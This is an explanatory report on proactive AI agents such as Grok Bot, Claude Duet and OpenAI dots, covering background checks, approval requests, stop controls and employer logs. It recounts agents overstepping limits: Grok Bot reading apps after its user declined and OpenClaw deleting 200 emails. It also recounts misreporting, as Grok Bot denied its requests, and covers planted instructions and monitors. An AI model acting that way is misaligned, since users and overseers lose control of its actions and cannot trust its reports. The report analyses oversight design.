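| Grok Bot | Periodic check-ins, besides the user's own routines | Read connected apps; outgoing messages wait as drafts by default | Drafts for each Bot; since 12 November, a team administrator can also stop the check-ins |

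OpenAI's limit on dots is the firmest of these because it applies to the tools and not just to the model's judgement. According to OpenAI's description of its product, reported by Engadget, a dot doing background research has no tool for sending email, so it can't send a reply even if it misjudges a message. Background reading can still lead to action. The dot that sent an invoice for one of OpenAI's testers had itself noticed that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication.

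Anthropic has Duet check only every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's plan much faster, according to Engadget. The interval is therefore little evidence of what Duet has authority to read. Users will be able to choose how often Duet messages them, but Duet may read just as much for a user who asks for fewer messages.

Grok Bot's limits mostly concern sending messages. *Message and collaborate*, a help page from xAI (now SpaceXAI), explains that a user can turn off drafts for a particular Bot, which then sends messages directly, subject to her other approval settings. But email from the Bot's own address always needs her approval if she didn't request it in chat. This exception is sensible because nobody is likely to be watching when a routine emails a customer at night.

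SpaceXAI also promised at the launch that Bots would "become more proactive" over time and pick up work before the user needs to ask. A human assistant also earns wider duties over time, but her employer usually notices and agrees. If a Bot starts doing more because it has learned more about its user, its authority has grown without anyone approving it.

### What NewCore found

In November 2026, the security company NewCore published the most detailed evidence so far of what an agent does between conversations. NewCore sells a gateway between AI agents and a business's applications, so it benefits when businesses worry about unsupervised agents. It provides Grok Bot to its own employees and routes every request their Bots make to connected apps through this gateway. When the gateway holds a request for approval, the employee gets a phone notification, and the request fails unless the employee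 approves it within three minutes.

NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two Bots made 31 requests over five days without being asked. They tried to access Google Calendar, Google Drive, Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion. The gateway blocked all 31 requests, so the Bots obtained no data.

The first employee had asked his Bot to look at his calendar. Hours later, at 18:50 and 19:40, the Bot tried to open the calendar without being asked, and it tried three more times the next day, according to BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. The requests on his phone led NewCore to investigate.

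Its researchers set up a second Bot on another account to see whether the same thing would happen. This Bot offered its owner a daily summary. He declined, closed the app and shut his laptop. But the Bot runs in the cloud, and that evening it tried twice to read a calendar in Notion.

On the fourth day, he gave the Bot real work in GitHub, Jira, Slack and Gmail. He approved each read from his phone, and each approval covered only that request. The Bot offered four times to continue without him. According to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié*, it offered to prepare a morning report, count code changes every evening, repeat other analyses, and accept meeting invitations. He refused every offer. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* quotes the Bot's reply: "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins."

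The employee's conversation with the Bot ended at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning, the Bot tried to open his Google Calendar, followed within minutes by Gmail, GitHub and Notion. A second burst of requests began at 11:13, and the gateway recorded twelve requests in total that morning. When the employee asked that afternoon what the Bot had been doing, it searched its history and told him that it had been inactive overnight and hadn't touched any of these apps. Only the gateway had a record of the requests. They didn't appear in his chat history, and Grok Bot hadn't notified him of them.

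Accounts differ on what the employee had refused. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, which relays an article in Ars Technica, describes four instructions not to act independently, while NewCore itself describes four declined offers. NewCore's version comes from the people involved and is more favorable to the Bot, which promised only to stop making offers and may have done so. But someone who turns down a morning report would reasonably expect the agent to leave his mail alone the next morning.

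His refusal failed because SpaceXAI's servers started the background checks on their own schedule, and nothing the model agreed to in the chat could change that schedule. The false denial probably had a similar cause. According to SocialMag, NewCore thinks the background checks were missing from the history that the model could consult. The Bot could therefore give a wrong answer without intending to deceive. It would have been accurate to say that it had no record of any requests. The employee couldn't find out what his agent had done by asking it.

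NewCore contacted SpaceXAI on 4 November, and support staff replied the next day that these were "proactive check-ins", a built-in feature that looks for useful tasks before the user asks. There was no way to turn them off. On 12 November, a switch labelled "Proactive Messages" appeared in the administrators' panel, but SpaceXAI left the check-ins on by default. UA.News reports that the company didn't answer Ars Technica's questions.

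SpaceXAI had disclosed in its documentation that a main Bot checks in on its own, but NewCore found no mention there that the checks reach connected apps. Elbadil's *روبوت «غروك بوت» ينفذ أفعالاً مرفوضة ويتجاهل الأوامر بالتوقف وينكرها* reports that a notice about automatic cycles appears during setup and vanishes in less than a minute, without asking for consent. People who subscribe on their own may still have no way to stop the checks except by disconnecting their apps. xAI's *Settings and notifications*, which the company updated the day after it added the administrators' switch, lists no control for stopping them among an individual member's settings. Muting a Bot's notifications doesn't stop its checks either, according to SocialMag.

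NewCore's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but its main finding is hard to dismiss because SpaceXAI confirmed the behaviour and then built a switch for it. The number of requests is less informative. NewCore studied two accounts for five days and reported seeing the checks on "multiple further accounts", but didn't say how many. The gateway also refused every request, so a Bot may have retried or moved on to another app where it would have stopped after a successful read. On an ordinary account, it might have made fewer requests but received the data.

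All 31 requests were to read data, according to Playtech.ro's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, which relays a report by Dark Reading. The connected apps would also have let the Bots send email, change calendar events or post in Slack. Elbadil reports that the Bot always asked before changing anything. NewCore therefore found agents that read data without being asked, but no background checks that changed data or messaged anyone.

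The NewCore employees had to approve each read separately, so the background requests clearly went beyond what they had authorised. SpaceXAI could argue that an ordinary user agreed to such reading when she connected her mailbox to a product it advertises as proactive, though she may have connected it only to find one booking.

### How often initiative is welcome

Reading in the background is useful only if the agent can tell what deserves attention. Lu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Proactive Agent*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper. Their models followed events on a user's computer and could offer to do a task or stay silent. A separate model, trained on human judgements, predicted whether the user would have accepted each offer.

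The best model recognised every occasion on which the user needed help, but only 49.8% of its offers were acceptable, so about half were false alarms. The researchers' headline measure combines the share of needs that the model recognised (recall, *R*) with the share of its offers that were acceptable (precision, *P*):

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2 × 0.498 × 1 / 1.498 ≈ 66.5%.

The model scored 66.5%, the highest in the test, but a user would have had to turn down half of its offers.

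Timing also affects how people respond. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues followed 15 professional programmers for five days as an assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, for instance after they had rejected an edit. A daily briefing like Duet's may have an advantage because a user can read it between tasks.

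*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with 18 programmers, compared an assistant that only answered prompts with versions that could start work themselves. The proactive versions made people more efficient but also disrupted them. Disruption fell when the assistant showed where it was working and what it was doing. Grok Bot's background checks left out that information.

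Finding a forgotten obligation among many documents is harder than commenting on code that is already on the screen. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented collections of workplace emails, documents and calendar entries, each containing a problem that nobody had pointed out. A model had to find the problem, identify its cause and choose a suitable remedy. The best performers, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did all three 40% of the time. The models in dots and Duet are much newer and would probably do better.

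None of these experiments tested an agent with standing access to a person's real work and private mail. Such an agent's suggestions may also take longer to check than suggestions about a programmer's own code, which the programmer can judge in seconds. A parent, for example, may have to open three messages to see whether a warning about a school form is correct.

False alarms are likely to remain common even with a better model, because most checks find nothing important. Suppose an agent checks every four hours, or 42 times a week, and 5% of the checks turn up something that matters. It recognises 90% of those matters and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other checks. The share of its alerts that are useful is then

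(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the scale of the problem. The user would get about two useful alerts a week and four false ones, which most people could tolerate if the alerts were short. If the agent acted on its conclusions instead, it would do four things a week that she didn't want. An agent therefore needs much stronger evidence to act than to send her a note.

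### "Read freely, act only when asked"

OpenAI's read-only research comes close to a simple rule for unprompted work, under which the agent may read whatever it can open but acts only on request. A provider can enforce this rule by withholding tools, as OpenAI says it does. Reading doesn't change the mailbox, and an agent under this rule could still have told Saxena about his tax notice. But the rule would also have allowed all 31 of the requests that NewCore blocked.

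The main objection is that reading can exceed the mandate, especially across contexts. Suppose the sales manager connects her work documents to the home agent one evening so it can find a train receipt. If the agent goes through them again on its own at seven the next morning, it brings her customers' information into an agent that serves her family. The customers expect her employer's staff to read their files, and she may have no right to allow more than that. What the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the model and, as NewCore points out, stays in transcripts and logs. Shane Mac's bank balances ended up in his company's Slack even though access to them was read-only.

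Spam filters have read everyone's mail for decades, and hardly anyone feels that they intrude. That is a fair defence of a background check that finds nothing and keeps nothing, but an agent can also remember the clinic's letter and write to the user's manager the next day. Agents would be more like spam filters if they discarded whatever they read in a background check and didn't use, and saved nothing from it to memory without telling the user.

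Reading also exposes the agent to planted instructions, and NewCore notes that recent attacks on office assistants started with these. An agent that goes through every inbox several times a day will almost certainly open a planted message, while one that reads only on request may never open it. Read-only tools limit the damage during the check, but the planted text may still influence the draft that the user later approves.

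The second half of the rule is too strict if it forbids preparation. A draft invoice does the user no harm if she deletes it, and having it ready is most of the benefit. In some emergencies she would also want the agent to act at once, for example by freezing a card after a suspicious payment at three in the morning. She can authorise that in advance, but the agent shouldn't infer permission from her general wish for a helpful assistant.

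A better rule would require the agent to ask for permission to read a source in the background separately from permission to connect to it. When the user adds a mailbox, the agent could ask, "May I look here when you haven't asked me to?" Saxena could say yes for his email, and Instinct would still find the tax notice. The sales manager could say yes for the family calendar and no for her work documents. Permission for each source is easier to enforce than permission for each topic, because an agent has to open a letter to learn that it comes from a clinic. Some people will agree without reading the question, but they will at least have seen it. Background reading of a company's data should be off until the company turns it on, which is the reverse of SpaceXAI's default.

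An agent should also tell users which controls it can't change. When the NewCore employee refused regular work for the fourth time, the most useful answer would have been that the Bot also ran checks in the background and couldn't switch them off from the chat. According to xAI's help page, Grok Bot has no switch to stop a user's Bots from messaging each other either, so the user has to tell them not to and ask each one to remember. Cursor advises users not to rely on memory alone for safety boundaries.

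Every background check should appear in the user's history, even if it found nothing. SpaceXAI already does something similar for routines, with a transcript that shows what ran and lets the user review the result. An entry such as "07:46, tried to read Google Calendar, no access" would have shown the NewCore employee that his refusal hadn't worked, more than three hours before the second burst.

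## Approvals, forbidden actions and the stop command

A history of an agent's background checks shows the user what it did while she was away. An approval request is a message that shows her a proposed action and lets her allow or refuse it before it happens. This protects her only if the request shows what matters and she reads it.

### From proposed action to execution

Suppose the sales manager tells her Grok Bot, "Send Dana the October prices." The model finds a file and proposes an email with it attached. A second model, Auto Review, examines the proposal before anything leaves her account. According to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, Auto Review covers commands, connector calls, use of the computer, changes to routines and work that a Bot hands to helpers. It can allow an action, require approval or refuse it. It doesn't examine what a Bot writes to its memory, so a mistaken note such as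 "Dana may see the margins" could affect later emails without anyone having approved the note.

If the email needs approval, the conversation shows the proposed operation and its inputs, and the sales manager chooses "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Deny". She should check the recipient and also open the attachment, because she can't tell from a file name like "prices_oct_v2" whether this is the version with the margins. SpaceXAI advises users not to approve an action whose target or effect they can't identify, and to ask the Bot for a plain explanation or a draft first.

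Users answer approval requests on their own devices, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. SpaceXAI's guide to approvals doesn't specify who answers when a Bot works in a thread with several people. Cursor requires a teammate's shared Bot to ask before it uses someone's accounts, which suggests that the account's owner should decide. But the owner may know little about the job. If a junior colleague has a shared Bot send Halden a reminder from the sales manager's mailbox, the colleague knows whether the reminder is correct, but only the manager can decide whether it goes out in her name. The approval request should therefore go to her and show who asked for the email.

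What happens to an unanswered approval request depends on how the work began. If the request comes from a chat the user is taking part in, it waits for her answer. If a routine, an event or another Bot started the work, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action doesn't run. That is the safe choice, since she may be asleep, but a routine that runs at night will rarely finish anything that needs approval. The expired request may still show a button that allows such actions in future. If she presses it in the morning to finish last night's job, she gives the Bot a lasting permission and still has to tell it to try again.

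Waiting for approval creates a different problem, because the facts can change in the meantime. If Dana leaves Halden between Monday's request and Thursday's approval, the agent should detect this before it sends the prices.

Once a user approves an email, the Bot sends it. Her answer applies only to that email. If the Bot has already copied the price list to a shared folder, refusing the email won't remove the copy. She may later have to show that she approved a different attachment from the one sent, so the most useful record would contain the request as she saw it, her answer and the result. Grok Bot has a log of Bots' actions that keeps entries for 90 days, but it is off by default and only enterprise customers can turn it on.

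### How four products divide the decision

| Product | What needs approval | How far people can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | Whatever Auto Review or an "Ask first" rule stops | Users can add rules of both kinds, but can't loosen a team's rules |
| Claude Duet | Payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages, among others | Payments and new accounts need approval every time |
| Dots | Whatever OpenAI's built-in rules require | Users can loosen or tighten the rules, but background research stays read-only |
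| Workspace agents | By default, every action that writes to an app | The builder can switch approval off for some apps, or set it for each action |

In Grok Bot, an "Ask first" rule overrides an "Allow automatically" rule when both match an action. Suppose the sales manager has told her Bot to ask before sending any external email. She gets tired of approving notes to Dana and adds a rule that allows them automatically. The new rule has no effect because Dana is still external, so the manager has to rewrite the first rule to exclude Dana. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a forgotten permission from cancelling a restriction. She could more easily overlook that her personal rules apply to only one desktop installation, so she has to write them again if she installs Grok Bot on a second desktop.

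Claude Duet's approval request shows the action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. Help Net Security reports that a separate automated check also assesses whether each action matches what the user wanted. Both the request and the check sit outside the model that does the work. If a web page contains the hidden text "the user has already approved this payment", the model might treat it as true, but it cannot approve the payment. A program approves much of what Duet does. For actions that don't need the user's approval, Anthropic relies on the same classifier as in its coding agent, according to The Indian Express.

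OpenAI's dots come with rules on when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add Custom Rules. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains that neither these rules nor the dot can lift the limits on background research. OpenAI also places a separate check before a dot's actions, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

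The builder of a workspace agent sets its approval rules for everyone who uses it. By default, OpenAI sets actions that write to an app to "Always ask", but the builder may be able to change this to "Never ask". If the sales manager does this for her renewals agent, which runs in Slack and uses her own mailbox, a colleague may be able to send email in her name without either of them seeing a draft. She would do better to set approval for each action, so that the agent can update a tracking sheet on its own but has to ask before it sends anything.

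### A purchase outside the rule

Annica Benning, whose Instinct agent booked the unwanted dinner, says it also bought her a bikini without her approval, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. She had returned a swimsuit to an online shop and asked the agent to suggest alternatives from the site. It sent her a link to approve its selection, and she says she got an email confirming the purchase even though she never approved it. She said Instinct sends an approval link for anything it does with a credit card, but this order used store credit. She couldn't cancel the order and was hoping to return the bikini.

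This is only her account, and her explanation may be a guess. The agent did send her a request, but the purchase didn't depend on her answer. Perhaps her approval releases the card details in an ordinary purchase, and a shop that already holds a customer's credit doesn't need them. If so, Instinct required her approval to use the card, but not to buy something.

An approval rule should cover an effect, such as spending the user's money, however the agent produces it. A rule about spending should therefore include gift cards and loyalty points. It should also include actions that cost nothing at first but can lead to a charge, such as signing up for a free trial that becomes a subscription, or making a dinner reservation like Benning's, which exposed her to a fee of $50 a head.

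Dots can also spend money in more than one way. According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, purchases through ChatGPT Wallet need the user's approval and a biometric check, but a dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods saved on shops' sites. The article recommends one rule for all spending. It adds that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. An agent could easily miss this distinction when someone writes, "Find me a coffee maker, up to $100."

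### Actions that approval can't unlock

Even if the user approves, Anthropic bars Duet from sharing identity numbers or passwords, accessing someone else's account, trading securities or moving money between bank accounts.

The agent is banned from opening the sales manager's husband's account because the account is his, so she can't give permission. She can authorise transfers between her own accounts, so the ban on those can only be there to protect her from mistakes and fraud. A criminal who plants an instruction in an email can get past an approval request if she carelessly taps to approve it, but an enforced ban would still block the transfer.

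Because transfers are banned, Duet can't move $20 from the sales manager's savings to her current account, although it can pay a shop $900 with approval. The ban also denies a disabled user who struggles with her bank's website help she may badly want. It seems reasonable during a research preview, while Anthropic is still learning how often its checks fail. If the checks prove reliable, small transfers between a user's own accounts would be a sensible first exception.

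OpenAI set similar limits on ChatGPT agent, the forerunner of dots. *Using Operator in line with our policies* told users not to automate stock trading, and not to automate decisions about employment, credit or housing without human involvement. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some financial tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests the model refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. An older OpenAI agent, Operator running on the o3 model, refused 98%.

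Those results are too old to establish how dots behave, but they show that a ban resting on training alone can weaken from one model to the next. A block in the harness is firmer, but hard to build for an agent with a browser. The software handles a click on a bank website's "Confirm" button like any other click, so the block needs some way to recognise what the click will do.

### An instruction that disappeared

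Some users set their own approval rule by typing it into the chat. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did this with OpenClaw in February 2026. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but after she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

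The software developer Simon Willison (2026) republished Yue's post with a description of her screenshot. The screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete mail in bulk, including one labelled "Nuclear option", which would trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. Yue wrote to ask what was going on. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

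Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the agent's behavior to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software compresses the earlier text to let work continue. On this occasion, the compressed text left out Yue's instruction, and the model carried on without the main condition of its job. This explanation is more useful than saying that the agent ignored her, as several reports do, including the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

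This also explains why her weeks of testing misled her. The small inbox she tested on probably never filled the model's context, so the tests didn't include the event that caused the failure. Trying an agent on an easy job first is sensible, but it reveals little about what the agent will do on a job ten times as long.

xAI's security page tells companies that "the strongest boundary is the one in the request itself". Yue's case is a good reason to doubt this. A boundary in a request can be the most precise one, because it fits the job, but it works only while the model can see it and follows it. The same goes for developers' rules on scope, if a model has only learned them in training. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked first in 91% of the cases where it should have. (OpenAI considered this an underestimate, and for critical actions such as payments the figure was between 99.9%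 and 100%.) A rule in the harness would have held up Yue's deletions whatever the model remembered. An even simpler protection was available, since she wanted only suggestions. For those, the agent needed to read her mail and had no need to delete anything.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked before every step would save its user no time. As an illustration, suppose it should ask when

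*a* × *p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *a* the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of asking, which is mostly her time.

Suppose the agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket for £500, and there is a 2% chance that it has the wrong date. If the user would catch the mistake 80% of the time, asking her to approve the purchase prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.02 × £500 = £8. That clearly justifies a question that takes up 20p worth of her time. If she gets so many requests that she would catch only one mistake in ten, asking prevents an expected loss of just £1.

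Asking about the ticket is still worthwhile, but asking about many smaller things no longer is. A question breaks even when the loss is *c* / (*a* × *p*), which is £12.50 for an attentive user and £100 for the tired one. An agent that has worn out its user's attention therefore can't usefully ask her about a £60 dinner.

Applied to one request at a time, the rule understates the cost of trivial questions, because every question also affects *a* for the others. Suppose the user gets ten requests a week like the one about the ticket, each with an expected loss of £10 if nobody checks it. If the agent also starts asking about calendar colours, and her chance of catching a mistake drops from 80% to 70%, she loses 10 × 0.1 × £10 = £10 of protection a week, on top of the 20p for each trivial question.

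A bigger problem is that the agent may have to estimate *p* itself. Benning's agent presumably found no fault with the dinner reservation, and an agent that has misread a message won't detect its mistake. When the possible loss is large, a rule that the agent must always ask first is safer than a calculation based on its confidence.

Nobody can sensibly put a price on *L* if the agent tells the sales manager's husband about her scan before she does. She can instead decide how many messages she would read to prevent one such mistake. At *p* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.8, each request has a 0.016 probability of catching an error, so she would read about 63 messages for every mistake she caught. She would probably accept that for messages that might reveal the scan, but she might not for messages that might give a plumber the wrong day. With *a* at 0.1, the number rises to 500, and hardly anyone would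 read that many with care.

An apology and a corrected price list may well repair a mistake with Dana, but a friend who learns that software wrote a condolence note may distrust every later message, and an explanation won't fully remove that suspicion. *L* also has to include losses to people who never see the approval request. A user who counted only her own losses would let her agent phone a courier all afternoon, ignoring the loss to him.

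### Why people click "allow"

The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of the agent's proposals if 2% were wrong.

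Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, apparently because of fatigue. Even early on, they missed more than four in five, so sending fewer requests would solve only part of the problem. Perhaps many couldn't tell at a glance what a command would do, or didn't care because it wasn't their own project. In the ticket example, asking a user who caught mistakes at these rates would save them an expected £1.70 early in the session and 50p later on.

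Anthropic ran this study on its own product and has an interest in agents that work without stopping. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. That comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

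People also turn off approval requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

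Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder was more skeptical, pointing out that these users don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran to the end. Nobody measured whether users interrupted at the right moments. They most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, which suggests that at least some were following the work.

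All of this concerns coding agents and may not apply to someone using an agent to arrange a birthday party. An email is easier to judge than a command, so the sales manager would probably notice a wrong recipient more often than the testers noticed a dangerous line of code. But a programmer watches an agent from a desk, while the sales manager may be reading its request in a taxi, and if the agent works overnight, she isn't there to interrupt it.

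Companies are responding by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic says of Duet that too many requests "teach people to tap through them", and in October it announced automatic checks as the default in most Claude apps. Automatic checks suit actions that are dangerous whoever asks for them, like uploading a password file to a public site, but are less suited to mistakes that only the user can recognise. No classifier can determine whether a user's husband knows about her scan unless she has told the agent, so the agent should mostly ask her about things like that.

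A single request can also cover several actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but people probably also read them more carefully. When Muse organised the paintball party, Shalini Dinesh could have approved one page with the wording, the guest list and the parents' numbers instead of a dozen separate texts. She would have had a good chance of spotting the merged guests.

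### Pausing, revoking and undoing

When something goes wrong, a user may want to stop the work, take away the agent's access or reverse what it has done. Each needs a different step:

| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or stop | Prevents further steps in the work it reaches | Finished actions, the agent's access, sometimes scheduled or delegated work |
| Revoke access | Prevents new reading and new actions in one service | Stored memories, copies and access to other services |
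| Undo | Reverses a finished action, if the service or the other person allows it | The agent's ability to do it again |

Pausing an agent often stops less than the user expects. A user can pause her dot from its profile, but according to Tom's Guide, she may have to separately stop scheduled tasks and any work it has passed to other OpenAI products. In Grok Bot's enterprise version, an administrator can terminate a member's cloud computer. This stops the running Bots, but the files remain, the member keeps her access, and her next session starts a fresh computer.

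Typing "stop" in the chat is the weakest way to stop an agent, because the model has to interpret the message like any other text. The NewCore employee's refusals in the chat had no effect on checks that SpaceXAI's servers had scheduled. Yue had to end the agent's processes on her own machine. A stop command should go straight to the harness, work from a phone and cover every helper and scheduled task at once. It should also show which steps the agent had finished, so the user knows what to repair.

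In 2025, OpenAI's agent paused without a stop command if it was signed in to an email or bank account in its browser and the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI called this Watch Mode. It was a strong protection, but it can't work for a product people buy to carry on tasks while they're away.

Revoking access is often the quickest remedy when an agent won't respond. Yue might have been able to cut OpenClaw off from her phone by removing its permission in her Google account. The agent would have kept running, but without access to her mail. Revoking access doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. Users of dots couldn't view or edit individual memories when the product launched, so removing one fact means resetting the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. Users who want to keep any of those tasks need to write them down first.

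Whether a user can undo an agent's action usually depends on someone else. Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash for 30 days, so a user has that long to recover messages an agent has only moved there. The restaurant waived its fee for Benning, but she couldn't cancel the bikini order.

An agent can make its actions easier to undo. It can archive an email instead of deleting it, hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, or book a fare with free cancellation. This also changes when it needs to ask for approval. If a refundable ticket cuts the possible loss from £500 to a £5 fee, asking an attentive user prevents an expected loss of only 8p, less than the 20p it costs her to answer. The agent can then book the ticket without asking and tell her the date and the last day to cancel, as long as she reads that message in time.

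## What an employer may see and control

An agent's approval requests go to its user, but at work, her employer also has a claim to set the agent's rules. It has systems to protect, and a promise the agent makes to a customer may bind the employer. How much the employer can see and change depends mostly on whose agent it is.

Problems can arise with either a private agent or a company one. The sales manager might connect her private agent to her company's Slack and customer database. Or she might tell an agent the company provides about her clinic appointment because she needs a meeting moved.

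### Who can see what

The preview of Claude Duet excludes Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, Business Today reports, so an employer has no way to administer it. Yet Duet can search Slack for missed messages, prepare payroll in Gusto and draft follow-ups from HubSpot, which stores customer records. That suits a small-business owner, who is her own employer, but when an employee connects the same services, business data goes into an agent that the business can't control.

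The employer can still limit an agent's access to its workspace. By default, Slack lets members install apps with agents, but an administrator can require approval first. Each app has scopes, the permissions that limit what it can read and do, and an administrator can check these before approving the app.

In the second situation, the employer controls much more, though the agent may feel private. According to Cursor, when a member chats with a shared Grok Bot, neither the colleague who owns the Bot nor those who manage it can read the conversation. Her employer could still see the text, because a company on the Enterprise plan can route it through its own security server.

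| | Her private agent in company systems | The company's agent, which knows about the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the logs | She sees her chat. The employer sees at most the requests that reach its own systems | The employer can see records of actions and sometimes content. She may see only her chat |
| Changing the rules | She does, within the provider's limits | An administrator does. She can usually only add stricter rules |
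| Keeping the data | The provider stores it under her account | The provider stores it, often under the employer's retention settings |
| Revoking access | The employer can cut the connection, but can't erase what the agent has learned | The employer can lock her out, and her private notes stay behind |

No one has all the relevant information in either case. With the private agent, the employer may see that something opened the Halden folder at seven, and the sales manager may see a summary at eight, but neither sees that the agent also saved half the folder to its memory. The provider has records of both what the agent opened and what it saved, but it doesn't know the company's rules and has no reason to compare the two. With the company's agent, an administrator may come across the appointment without knowing why it is there or whether her husband has heard about it.

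### One request through the company's controls

The sales manager's company has Grok Bot's Enterprise plan. She asks her work Bot, "Put my Halden notes in my own Google Drive so I can read them on the train." The notes are confidential, and several controls could stop the Bot from copying them there.

The earliest control is an inference hook, which checks each request before the model reads it. Cursor sends the request to an AI security server, run by the company or a vendor, which allows or denies it. According to xAI, the server can check the user's prompt as well as the web pages and app results that the Bot has gathered. But a new hook starts in "shadow mode", in which it only records what it would have refused. The hook also checks only what goes into the model, not what the Bot then does, whereas a gateway like NewCore's could refuse an upload.

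Next, the model reads her request together with the company's Team Rules, which members can't switch off. One of Cursor's example rules, "never move company data to personal accounts", covers this case. But a Team Rule is only text that guides the model, so it works only if the Bot recognises that the notes belong to the company and the Drive doesn't, and then follows the rule.

If the Bot proposes the upload anyway, Auto Review examines it. An administrator can add a rule that requires approval before any upload and can stop members from turning the review off. This lock is off by default, and without it, a shared Bot runs unreviewed in chats where nobody can answer an approval request. However, the approval request goes to the sales manager, who wants the upload. It may remind her of company policy, but it won't stop her if she doesn't care.

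Finally, a company can limit which services its Bots use. In the connector policy, an administrator decides which apps members may connect. Blocking Google Drive there doesn't stop a Bot from opening the Drive website in a browser, so the company also needs a network policy that limits which sites its Bots' computers can reach. If the company uses Google Drive itself, the network policy can't block an employee's private Drive without blocking the company's too, because both have the same web address.

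An honest employee would probably run into at least one of these controls and think again. A determined one could photograph her screen.

Most of the controls come only with the Enterprise plan. On the Teams plan, every member has Grok Bot automatically, and the administrator cannot turn it off. The company gets Team Rules and the connector policy, but no network controls, enforced review or logs of what Bots do. Smaller firms are therefore less able to monitor their staff or to find out what happened when something goes wrong.

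OpenAI's controls for workspace agents focus more on who may build an agent. At launch, the agents were off by default in Enterprise workspaces. An administrator who enables them can decide separately who may run agents, build them, publish them, and publish them with a shared login. As of April 2026, administrators could also set connector constraints for a whole workspace, as builders could for a single agent. A limit on email domains, for example, would stop an agent from emailing notes to an employee's private address even if the model would have sent them.

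### What ends up in the logs

Grok Bot's audit logs cover administration, such as who created a Bot, connected an app or changed a routine. They leave out prompts, responses and the Bot's actions, according to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*. A separate, optional log called Action Recording covers the actions, and a company can keep the entries beyond the usual 90 days by exporting them.

Action Recording mostly stores metadata, meaning facts about an action without its content. It records each tool the Bot used, how the step ended, and whether a person or an automatic check allowed it. It leaves out message text, file paths and the details the Bot passed to a tool. When a Bot operates a screen, the log counts the screenshots but doesn't keep them.

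This design is careful, but it shows an employer too little in some cases and too much in others. If the Bot emails Dana the price list with the margins, the log will show that the Bot sent an email, when it did so and who approved it, but presumably not the recipient or the attachment. An investigator would have to look for those in the company's mailbox. For web browsing, the log keeps each page's title and its address, minus any search terms. An administrator could learn nearly as much from a title such as "Prepare for your MRI" as from the clinic's letter.

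OpenAI's logs for large customers also cover the messages that agents write, their requests to connected apps, and each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. Administrators can get a trace of every run. About 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes, and the log files can't be changed afterwards. If the sales manager mentions her scan to a workspace agent and then deletes the memory, the deletion adds an entry and leaves the earlier ones in place.

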